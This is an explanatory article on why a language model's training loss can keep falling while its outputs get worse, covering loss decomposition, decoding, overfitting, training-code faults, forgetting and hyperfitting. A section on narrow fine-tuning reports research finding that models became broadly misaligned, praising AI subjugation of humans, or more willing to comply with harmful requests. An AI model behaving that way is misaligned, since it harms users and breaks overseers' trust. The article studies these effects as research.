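# When falling training loss coexists with degrading outputs

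## What does a falling training loss measure, and what does it leave out?

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a passage and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. A program can use the model to write by repeatedly picking a piece and appending it to the passage. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its computations, to lower the training loss. For most language models, this loss measures how little probability the model gave to the pieces that actually came next in a large collection of text.

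A falling training loss usually indicates that a model is improving, but the loss can keep falling while the model's writing becomes repetitive, uniform, less accurate, or incoherent over long passages. Several separate mechanisms produce this. Knowing what the loss averages, and under what conditions, helps explain how.

### From text to a single number

Models work on tokens, short strings from a fixed list that holds common words whole and rarer words in pieces. The list, or vocabulary, of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has 50,257 entries. At each position in a training text, the model turns the preceding tokens into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability on the token that really came next. Training minimises the average over all $N$ positions, the cross-entropy:

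$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $q$ is the model's probability for it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

If a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 nats, which average 1.39. If more training raises the last probability to 0.25, the average drops to 1.16. Confident mistakes produce large losses, so a token that the model gave a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 nats.

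Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. An average loss of 1.39 nats gives a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing evenly among four tokens. A model that spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has a loss of ln(50,257), or about 10.8. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka suggests checking for roughly that value before training starts, because a much lower one can come from a bug in the code.

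The held-out loss is the same average, computed on text the model did not train on. In the pretraining studies below, that text comes from large corpora written mostly by people. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Comparisons between them therefore use bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the raw text in bytes.

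Researchers also use perplexity to grade generated text by how much probability another model assigns to it. This is different from grading a model by its predictions, and it can be misleading. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives examples in which a continuation full of repetitions has one of the two lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence with an unusual pairing of words has the highest.

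### The loss has two parts

Let $p$ be the true distribution of the next token after some prefix, meaning the frequencies with which the source of the text would continue it. The expected loss of a model $q$ is then

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The first term, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text itself is on average. It is low when a few options have nearly all the probability. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model, the extra loss from using $q$ in place of $p$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. Averaging over prefixes extends the identity to a whole corpus.

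So the loss can fall because the model fits better, or because the data became easier to predict. Suppose that after a certain prefix writers put "rain" 70% of the time and "snow" 30%. The entropy is 0.611 nats. A model that gives each word 50% has a loss of 0.693, of which 0.082 is divergence. If the corpus is then replaced by one in which "rain" follows 95% of the time and "snow" 5%, and the model gives "rain" 80% and "snow" 20%, the loss drops to 0.292. But the divergence rises to 0.094, so the model fits the new data slightly worse than it fit the old.

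A loss curve doesn't show how much of the loss is the floor and how much is the model's divergence from the true distribution. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) points out that the divergence can't be estimated in general, because it depends on the true distribution, which is unknown. Researchers can at most guess at the floor. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fits the usual formula for how loss shrinks with model size and data, using models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. The constant that remains when both grow without limit is 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.6. That interval is much wider than the difference between rival training recipes, which is often a few hundredths.

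Fixing the evaluation text solves most of the problem, because its entropy then stays constant and any fall in expected loss on it must come from the divergence. If the training text changes during training, however, training loss can also fall because the new text has lower entropy. Text from another model is often more predictable than human text, which is one reason loss can fall during model collapse, the degradation that can follow repeated rounds of training on generated data. The identity also applies to expected loss over fresh text, so a model that has memorised a finite training set can have a training loss well below the entropy of the source.

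### Predicting text and producing it

During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, a method called teacher forcing. If it puts most of its probability on the wrong token, the loss at that position goes up, but the next prediction still starts from the correct text. In use, each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so one poor choice can lead to a context unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

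Between the probabilities and the finished text stands a decoding rule, which the loss never touches. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, extends each of them, retains those with the highest total probability and finally returns the best complete one it found. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability. Most practical systems sample with modifications:

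- Temperature $\theta$ raises each probability to the power $1/\theta$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.35 nats. As $\theta$ approaches zero the rule becomes greedy.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p or nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

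The same model, with the same training loss, can write well under one sampling rule and badly under another. Raschka notes that a very low temperature or a narrow top-k can make the output repetitive, while a high temperature lets in many unlikely tokens. Comparing outputs under a few settings is a quick way to check whether the problem is in the model.

### Later stages lower different quantities

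Most models that people use have gone through more training after this first stage, pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on prompts with example answers, often computing the loss only on the answer tokens. It still minimises cross-entropy, but on a much narrower body of text.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or a model has judged better. Its loss typically depends on how much training has raised the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's.

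In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The aim is to raise the average reward, and the calculation does not require a reference text.

The loss curves from these stages do not share a common scale. "Worse output" can also mean several things. Individual answers may become less accurate or less sensible. Answers to the same prompt may become more alike, even if each one is as good as before. A long output may start well and then lose coherence, loop or contradict itself, which tests with short answers will miss.

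For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, helps to tell lost accuracy from lost variety. If each independent sample solves a given problem with probability $s$, then pass@k is $1-(1-s)^k$, and a benchmark score averages this over problems. If model A solves each of two problems half the time, and model B always solves the first and never the second, both have a pass@1 of 50%. At $k=16$, model A scores above 99.99% and model B still scores 50%.

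### What an average hides

Cross-entropy mixes up being right with being sure. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, isolate this in a simple setting: a two-way choice in which the model always puts probability $c$ on its pick and is right a fraction $a$ of the time. The loss is

$$-a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c)$$

A model that is right 90% of the time with 99.9% confidence has a loss of 0.69, while one that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has a loss of 0.50. Choosing by loss would therefore favor the less accurate model. That may be sensible if the probabilities matter, but under greedy decoding users see only the model's top choices.

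A single error adds less to the average loss when the output is longer. For a broad class of transformers, the standard architecture of language models, the same paper proves that a model which confidently copies some string of bits at every length must fail to copy other long strings, at nearly the same loss. For example, a model might copy a long run of zeros correctly but miss the last bit when the same run ends in a one. The copy is then wrong, but the loss averages that one error over the whole string. Veličković and colleagues saw this pattern in a small transformer that they trained only to copy and, more noisily, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

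An average over whole answers can also hide failures on rare but real cases. Chen and colleagues define a model's coverage profile at $N$ as the probability that an answer drawn from the data is one to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of its true probability, so lower is better. The KL divergence is the mean logarithm of the ratio of true to model probability, while the coverage profile measures how often that ratio is at least $N$. In their experiment on reasoning over graphs, the KL divergence improved steadily during training while coverage at times got worse, and for large $N$ pass@N followed coverage more closely. Cross-entropy could even be negatively correlated with pass@N. The task was synthetic, but it shows that a model can improve on average while becoming less likely to produce answers that sampling would need to find.

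### How well held-out loss predicts quality

Among models that share their pretraining data, loss on general text is strongly linked to benchmark performance. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions for over 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models in training), and the points followed smooth curves. Changing the model size or optimiser settings hardly moved the curves, nor did replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, but changing the pretraining data moved them a great deal. Qin and colleagues found that runs on repeated text and runs on paraphrased text also fell on one curve relating held-out loss to benchmark results. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) base a method for comparing architectures on this regularity, and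 warn that it breaks when the data change.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or declined. On one question-answering test, measuring held-out loss on program code instead of web text reversed which of two training corpora looked better.

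These findings conflict less than they seem to. Two models with equal loss can perform alike on a task even if nobody could have predicted how performance on that task would change with loss, or if performance worsens as loss falls. Some of the irregularity comes from the scoring. Accuracy on a single benchmark is noisy in small models, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports smoother trends with bits per byte. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used models of 150 million parameters and found that every variant with lower held-out loss than the baseline also had higher average accuracy, but loss did not reliably rank the variants among themselves. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy.

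After further training or compression, loss predicts performance less reliably, and noise does not explain why. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. For a Llama-2 model with one billion parameters, a value of 0.5 gave the lowest held-out loss after pretraining, but 1.0 gave the best average results after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets. At four billion parameters, 1.0 was best on both measures. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar reversal for the learning-rate schedule. Mayilvahanan's group had found that such settings barely matter, but they tested models before fine-tuning, so both results can be true. Among compressed models, *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) found that perplexity on held-out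 Wikipedia text ranked compression methods correctly for financial classification but incorrectly for numerical questions.

Within fine-tuning, held-out loss still helps somewhat to predict output quality. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared runs with the same model, dataset and recipe, and found rank correlations between loss and judged quality of −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with higher quality. At −0.38, choosing the run with the lowest loss would pick the wrong one fairly often.

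Much of the favourable evidence is limited because it comes from tests with short or ready-made answers. Qin's group scored mathematics and coding problems by the loss on a reference solution, which is also teacher forcing, so held-out loss predicting those scores is weak evidence about free-running text. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing free-running text in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles where the models had to generate their own reasoning and were rewarded only if every move was right. Loss on held-out human games still predicted pass@1 after reinforcement learning, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value, and a language model with one billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.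 Pass@16, however, stayed nearly flat and sometimes slipped during reinforcement learning in all but the smallest chess model, while pass@1 kept climbing.

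## Is the cause overfitting, forgetting or a fault in the training code?

When a model's outputs get worse while its training loss falls, it makes sense to check the common causes first, which are that the model has memorised its training examples, the training code contains a fault, or new training has damaged older abilities that the loss doesn't measure. Developers usually start by comparing training loss with held-out loss. That comparison detects memorisation, but it misses many coding faults and can falsely indicate a problem in a model whose writing has improved.

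### Overfitting and repeated data

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new text. Its training loss keeps falling, while its loss on held-out text from the same source flattens and then rises. In the extreme case, memorisation, the model can reproduce training passages token by token.

In the earlier example, writers continue a prefix with "rain" 70% of the time and "snow" 30%. If the training set contains that prefix once, followed by "rain", and the model trains on it until it gives "rain" a probability of 99%, the training loss there drops to 0.01 nats. The expected loss at that prefix in new text is 1.39, more than twice the 0.61 of a perfect model, but greedy decoding still produces "rain", the more likely word. If the training example had continued with "snow", the expected loss would be 3.23 and greedy decoding would produce the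 less likely word. Held-out loss therefore rises either way, but the model's top choice gets worse only if the memorised example was untypical.

Repeating data encourages overfitting, because each pass raises the probability of the same tokens again. How much repetition is harmful depends on the stage of training. For pretraining, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text worked nearly as well as fresh text, but that the benefit of further passes shrank quickly.

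Fine-tuning on long written-out reasoning can tolerate many more passes over the same examples. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) gave every run 51,200 updates of one example each and varied the number of different examples. After one pass over 51,200 examples, the base model Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on two sets of competition mathematics and a graduate-level science test. After 32 passes over 1,600 examples, it averaged 39%, and its top prediction matched essentially every token in a sample of the training set. Held-out loss kept rising even after the scores levelled off.

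Some of that gain came from models learning to finish their answers, since an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Single-pass models completed only 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Too many passes can also hurt performance. The smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at 29% after 8 passes and fell to 12% after 128.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage for repetition in Qwen3-14B. Sixteen passes over about 20,000 mathematics solutions did no clear harm when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, decayed over the run. With twice the learning rate and no decay, scores fell broadly, even in mathematics, and the answers grew longer again.

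Memorisation can also harm a model in ways that don't show up in the main test score. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B after 3 and 10 passes of fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The checkpoints' accuracy on the school-level test GSM8K was almost identical, at 75.6% and 76.4%, but the later checkpoint's perplexity on the test solutions was about 4.5 times as high. On six mathematics tests further from the training data, the later checkpoint averaged 2.1 points lower than the earlier one. With a harmless opening sentence added, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together", it averaged 1.7 points lower on GSM8K.

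These differences are small, and one of the six tests went the other way. Ruan and colleagues suggest that accuracy holds up because a problem usually has several valid solutions. Perplexity on the test set measures the probability of one written solution, and a model can assign that solution a very low probability but still reach the right answer another way.

### Faults that leave the loss curve looking healthy

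A transformer computes its predictions for all positions of a training passage at once, and the causal mask stops each position from using the tokens after it. If the mask is missing, or if the code doesn't shift the targets by one position, the model has access to the token it is supposed to predict and learns to copy it. Training loss then falls towards zero. Held-out loss usually falls too, because the evaluation runs through the same faulty code, so no gap appears between the two. When the model generates text from its own output, there is no answer to copy, and the result is close to gibberish.

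An implausibly low loss can be a sign of a fault in the training code. Qin and colleagues fitted a floor of about 1.35 nats per token for pretraining text, so a small model that reaches 0.1 on new general text can almost certainly see the tokens it is supposed to predict. To test the causal mask, a developer can change the last token of a passage and run the model again. Predictions at earlier positions should not change. Printing a few inputs beside their targets will show whether the code failed to shift the targets by one token.

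Leakage can also happen in the data, when the training set contains copies of held-out text. Memorising them lowers both losses, so the held-out loss no longer detects overfitting. Searching for long strings shared by both sets, or testing on text newer than the training data, helps to reveal the leakage.

The fault can also be in the loss mask, a list of ones and zeros that fine-tuning code uses to mark which tokens count towards the loss. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes this problem for agents, meaning models that call tools such as a web browser and read the results. The loss should cover the model's own reasoning, tool calls and answers, but not the results that the tools return. If it covers those too, the model learns to make up tool results instead of calling the tool.

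The average loss can fall even when the loss on the model's own actions rises. Suppose that 90% of the tokens come from web pages and 10% from the model's actions. If the loss on the web pages falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the loss on the actions rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the overall loss still falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

The opposite fault is a mask of all zeros. The Qwen3.5 models come with a chat template, which sets out how to format a conversation as a single string. According to Verma, that template lacks the markers that a popular training library needs to find the assistant's turns. When a developer asks for loss on those turns only, some versions of the library stop with an error. Others return an all-zero mask, and the model learns nothing, though the loss curve can still look plausible. Verma recommends having the code check that the mask is as long as the token sequence and contains some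 ones, then reading one decoded example with the mask laid over it.

A correctly trained model can still produce bad outputs if the serving setup differs from the training setup. The serving software may apply another prompt template, expect tool calls in another syntax, or leave out the small set of weights that fine-tuning added. Both losses still look fine because the training code computes them on correctly formatted text. A checkpoint that writes well in the training code's own generation test but badly on the server suggests this problem. Comparing the exact token sequences in both usually locates the difference, and sending one real request through the whole serving system shows whether tool calls work.

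Verma's account comes from one practitioner's projects and doesn't show how common these faults are. But the checks take minutes, and a missed fault can waste an entire run.

### Forgetting

Training on new data can damage what a model could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, define it by comparing losses on two datasets. If $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters of the base model and $\theta_1$ for those after fine-tuning, then

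$$L(\theta_1, D_{\text{new}}) < L(\theta_0, D_{\text{new}}) \quad\text{while}\quad L(\theta_1, D_{\text{old}}) \gg L(\theta_0, D_{\text{old}})$$

Held-out examples of the new task don't reveal forgetting, because the loss on them can improve along with the training loss. Detecting it requires testing the model's older abilities and comparing the results with the base model's scores on the same tests.

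Two runs can reach the same training loss and forget different amounts. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters on dialogue data at a range of learning rates. At equal training loss, the runs with higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability. The internal representations of these runs had also turned further away from those of the base model.

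As an update step gets longer, each increase in length lowers the loss by less, but the change in the model's representations grows roughly in proportion to the length. Suppose a step of length 1 lowers the loss by 0.5 and a step of length 0.2 lowers it by 0.18. Three of the short steps then lower the loss by about 0.54 while changing the representations only 60% as much as the long step.

But a drop at one checkpoint may not last. When Ren and colleagues trained base models on mathematics, scores for coding, science and instruction following often fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting values. Qwen3-14B's score on a graduate-level science test rose from 44% to 63% after eight passes through the training data, which contained no science. Someone who stopped after one pass could have mistaken incomplete training for permanent forgetting. However, training on low-quality solutions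 left most scores below the base model's, and weaker models gained little or got worse.

### When longer pretraining makes forgetting worse

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found cases where a better base model did not give a better fine-tuned model, and named the effect catastrophic overtraining. They took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned each one on the same dialogue data, choosing the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did about 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of the 1.5-trillion-token version.

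To find out why, the researchers pretrained much smaller models, of 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity to parameter changes grows. Later, the sensitivity can grow faster, and the loss after fine-tuning starts to rise.

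Springer and colleagues also derive this turning point for a two-layer linear network of width $d$. The network learns features one at a time, from the strongest, $\sigma_1$, to the weakest. Learning feature $n$ removes an error of $\sigma_n^2$. But noise of variance $\gamma^2$ in the parameters now also acts through that feature, which adds an error of $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. The loss of the noisy network therefore changes by at least

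$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Once the next feature is weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, learning it makes the noisy network worse, even though it makes the undisturbed one better.

The cause of the growing sensitivity in real models is less clear. The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had both seen more tokens and been trained at a lower rate. Rofin and colleagues argue that the falling rate matters a great deal, because it lets training settle in sharper regions, where a small change in the parameters has a large effect on the loss. In SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, forgetting and sharpness both increased suddenly when the rate began to drop. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

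Springer's small models are evidence against the learning rate being the only cause. All of them ended pretraining with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. But a longer schedule also contains more steps at low rates, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the number of tokens.

The size of the risk for large models is also uncertain. In the same tests, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Someone who already has a base model can reduce the damage by fine-tuning at a lower learning rate, though the model sometimes learns the new task less well.

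### Narrow training with broad side effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave harmful advice and praised the subjugation of humans by AI when asked about unrelated subjects. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of such questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain it.

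This differs from forgetting because the model can remain capable while its behaviour changes. Loss on further examples of insecure code would not reveal the problem.

Ren and colleagues saw a milder side effect after training models on only correct mathematics solutions. The models became more willing to comply with harmful requests, and their reasoning included justifications such as "for educational purposes" before they complied. The effect was much larger when the solutions included long reasoning than when the researchers had removed it.

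### Hyperfitting

In the cases so far, a rising held-out loss was harmless at best. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* that the same training that made held-out loss much worse also made the writing better. They fine-tuned pretrained models for 20 passes over 2,000 fiction excerpts, each 256 tokens long, until the training loss was close to zero. They used a very low learning rate to preserve what the models had learned in pretraining.

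The researchers then gave each model the first 32 tokens of 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News. The models wrote continuations with greedy decoding, which often makes base models repeat themselves. Three paid annotators compared each continuation with the human original, without knowing which was which. The table gives the percentage of judgements in which annotators preferred the model's text or rated the two equally good, for texts with a total length of 256 tokens.

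| Model | Original, greedy | Original, sampled | Hyperfitted, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9 | 21.1 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 | 38.5 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4 | not tested | 52.4 |

The gain over greedy decoding is large for every model, but the gain over sampling is smaller and was measured with only one set of sampling options. For texts of 128 tokens, the hyperfitted 8B model did only about as well as sampling, at 50.1% against 50.5%.

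Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity on the same 300 human-written texts rose from 13.1 to 103, a loss increase from 2.57 to 4.63 nats. This is mostly because the model became more confident. The average probability of its top token rose from 48% to 74%, so the loss was very high whenever the human author chose another word. In one news text, the hyperfitted model gave "Manchester" a probability near zero, but then gave "United" 92.8% after "Manchester". Neither word appears in the fiction it trained on.

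Copying doesn't account for the better ratings. Fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared more than 10 consecutive tokens with the training passages, though a few shared up to 40. Blocking the 8B model from continuing any five-token sequence from the training set lowered its score only from 42.9% to 41.2%.

Carlsson and colleagues propose a hypothesis that they call top-rank encouragement. A model with moderate loss can still rank poor candidates first, but training to near-zero loss forces the correct token to the top almost every time. They suggest that the model then tends to rank a suitable token first on new text too. The training data don't fully determine which token that is, since about 30% of the top predictions changed when the researchers trained on the same passages in a different order.

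The improvement came with some loss of knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the 8B model lost about 6 points and DeepSeek about 1. The annotators chose the continuation they preferred, so their ratings don't measure accuracy.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, tested whether hyperfitting does more than lower the temperature. They trained TinyLlama for 260 passes on 2,000 examples, then lowered the original model's temperature to 0.59 so that its entropy matched the hyperfitted model's. About 60% of two-token sequences in the original model's text were repeats, with or without the lower temperature, compared with 14% in the hyperfitted model's text.

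That comparison is limited evidence, because temperature never changes which token ranks first, and greedy decoding uses only that token. The token rankings are stronger evidence, because about 39% of the tokens that the hyperfitted model selected had not ranked first in the original model, and 13% had ranked below tenth.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned to favour certain tokens regardless of context. They added a fixed amount to the original model's scores for the 500 tokens that hyperfitting had promoted most. Repetition got slightly worse with a small boost and much worse with a large one, so the promotion must depend on context. The network changed most in its last layer, and training only the last five layers, through small added matrices, removed much of the repetition.

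The result held less well for some models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, full hyperfitting left repetition almost unchanged, at 65% compared with 66%, although training through added matrices cut it to 25%. Li and colleagues collected no human ratings, and their main measures track variety of wording, which incoherent text can also have. Carlsson's annotations therefore remain the best evidence that people prefer the results.

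### What a gap between the losses can show

If a gap between training loss and held-out loss opens during training, the model is fitting its training examples better than new text. This inference is safe only if both sets of text come from the same source. Held-out text that is harder or on another subject produces a gap before the first update, so the first step is to measure both losses on the base model.

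Held-out loss can rise because the model has become overconfident as well as because its top choices have got worse, so the size of the gap between training and held-out loss does not show whether the writing has got worse. In Li's experiment with TinyLlama, held-out perplexity rose roughly tenfold, but the share of held-out tokens that the model's top prediction got wrong stayed fairly stable.

It therefore helps to record that share alongside the loss. Another check is to find the single temperature that gives the lowest loss on held-out text. If using that temperature removes most of the increase in held-out loss, the main problem is overconfidence, which still matters to anyone who relies on the model's probabilities or wants several different answers from it.

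A small gap between training and validation loss does not rule out a code fault or forgetting. Targets leaked into the input lower both losses, and forgetting affects text that neither loss covers. A developer who finds no gap still has to read the model's outputs and rerun the tests that the base model passed.

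## How can small errors per token ruin a whole output?

A model can write poor long outputs even when it fits new text as well as its training text, the code has no bugs, and the model has forgotten nothing. One wrong step in a proof can spoil everything after it, but it barely changes a loss averaged over tokens.

### A good loss from a model that mostly writes noise

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe an extreme case, which they credit to an earlier paper by van den Oord and Dambre. They had images in mind, but the argument also works for text. Take a good model $g$ and a model $u$ that produces random tokens. At the start of each document, a combined model $m$ picks $g$ with a probability of 1% or $u$ with a probability of 99%, and keeps to that choice until the end. So 99 of every 100 documents it writes are noise. The probability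 it gives to a document $x$ is

$$m(x) = 0.01\,g(x) + 0.99\,u(x) \;\ge\; 0.01\,g(x)$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$-\ln m(x) \;\le\; -\ln g(x) + \ln 100$$

The combined model's loss therefore exceeds the good model's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, per document. For a 1,000-token document, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token, much less than the usual difference between training recipes.

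Teacher forcing helps hide the noise. Suppose the good model gives a real first token a loss of 3 nats, while the noise model spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary, giving the same token a loss of 10.8 nats. The token is then about 2,500 times as probable under the good model as under the noise model. After that token, the combined model puts 96% of its weight on the good component, and after a second such token, more than 99.99%. Nearly all of the 4.6 nats of extra loss comes from the first token, and the combined model then predicts about as well as the good model.

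The example shows that a model's outputs can change completely while its loss barely changes. It doesn't describe how trained models usually fail, because the model would produce noise only when writing from scratch. If a user supplied a real opening passage, the model would continue it with good text.

The reason is the direction of the KL divergence in the loss. This direction, forward KL, averages over text from the real source $p$. It penalises the model $q$ for giving real text too little probability, but noise costs the model only the probability that it takes away from real text. Reverse KL averages over the model's own text instead:

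$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Reverse KL penalises a model for writing things the real source would hardly ever produce. If noise makes up one in a million real documents and 99% of the model's, and the model is otherwise accurate, forward KL is 4.6 nats and reverse KL is 13.6. If noise makes up one in a billion real documents, forward KL is still 4.6 but reverse KL rises to 20.5.

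Developers can't train directly on reverse KL, because they don't know the true probability of what the model writes. Reverse KL can also penalize omissions only lightly. A model that reproduces half of the source perfectly and never produces the other half has a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats, while its forward KL is infinite.

### From one bad token to a bad output

Bad text can also enter one token at a time. Suppose that at every position a model puts 1% of its probability on tokens that would ruin the text, and is otherwise perfect. Its loss rises by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. If it samples 500 tokens and the errors are independent, the probability that none of them ruins the text is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%.

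Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around to ask how long a task a model can complete. With a success rate of $p$ per step, the length at which the chance of finishing without error drops to $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Raising the per-step accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. Small gains in accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible, although Yann LeCun argued from similar assumptions in 2023 that models that write one token at a time are doomed.

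The formula's result depends heavily on its assumptions that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers. If 10% of 500-token outputs have a 10% error rate per token and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but 90% of outputs are clean instead of 0.7%. If errors are independent but the model recovers from half of them, about 8% of outputs have no unrecovered errors. If it recovers from nine in ten, 61% have none.

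### Models that err more after seeing errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

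Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones with a chosen share of errors. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that long inputs cause some of the decline. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the history increased. Errors in the history also reduced the accuracy of models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history was correct.

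One explanation from Sinha and colleagues is that models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text. A transcript full of arithmetic mistakes probably continues with more mistakes, so a model can make errors because it predicts such transcripts well. If this is right, lowering the loss further may not solve the problem.

Qwen3's thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the training rewards success instead of likely text, or because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. Limiting the history to the most recent turns helped the other models, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on older turns.

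Results from agents are consistent with a smaller effect in more realistic tasks. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent succeeded in 40.1% of runs that had no failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of the history. But harder tasks cause more failed actions, so this comparison exaggerates the harm done by the history itself.

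They therefore stopped runs partway and added one to three failed actions that left the simulated house unchanged, without reducing the number of actions the agent had left. Success fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points, while adding neutral text of the same length lowered it by 0.9 to 5.9 points. In matched comparisons, the failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral text did. Removing one existing failed action raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, although this also shortened the history.

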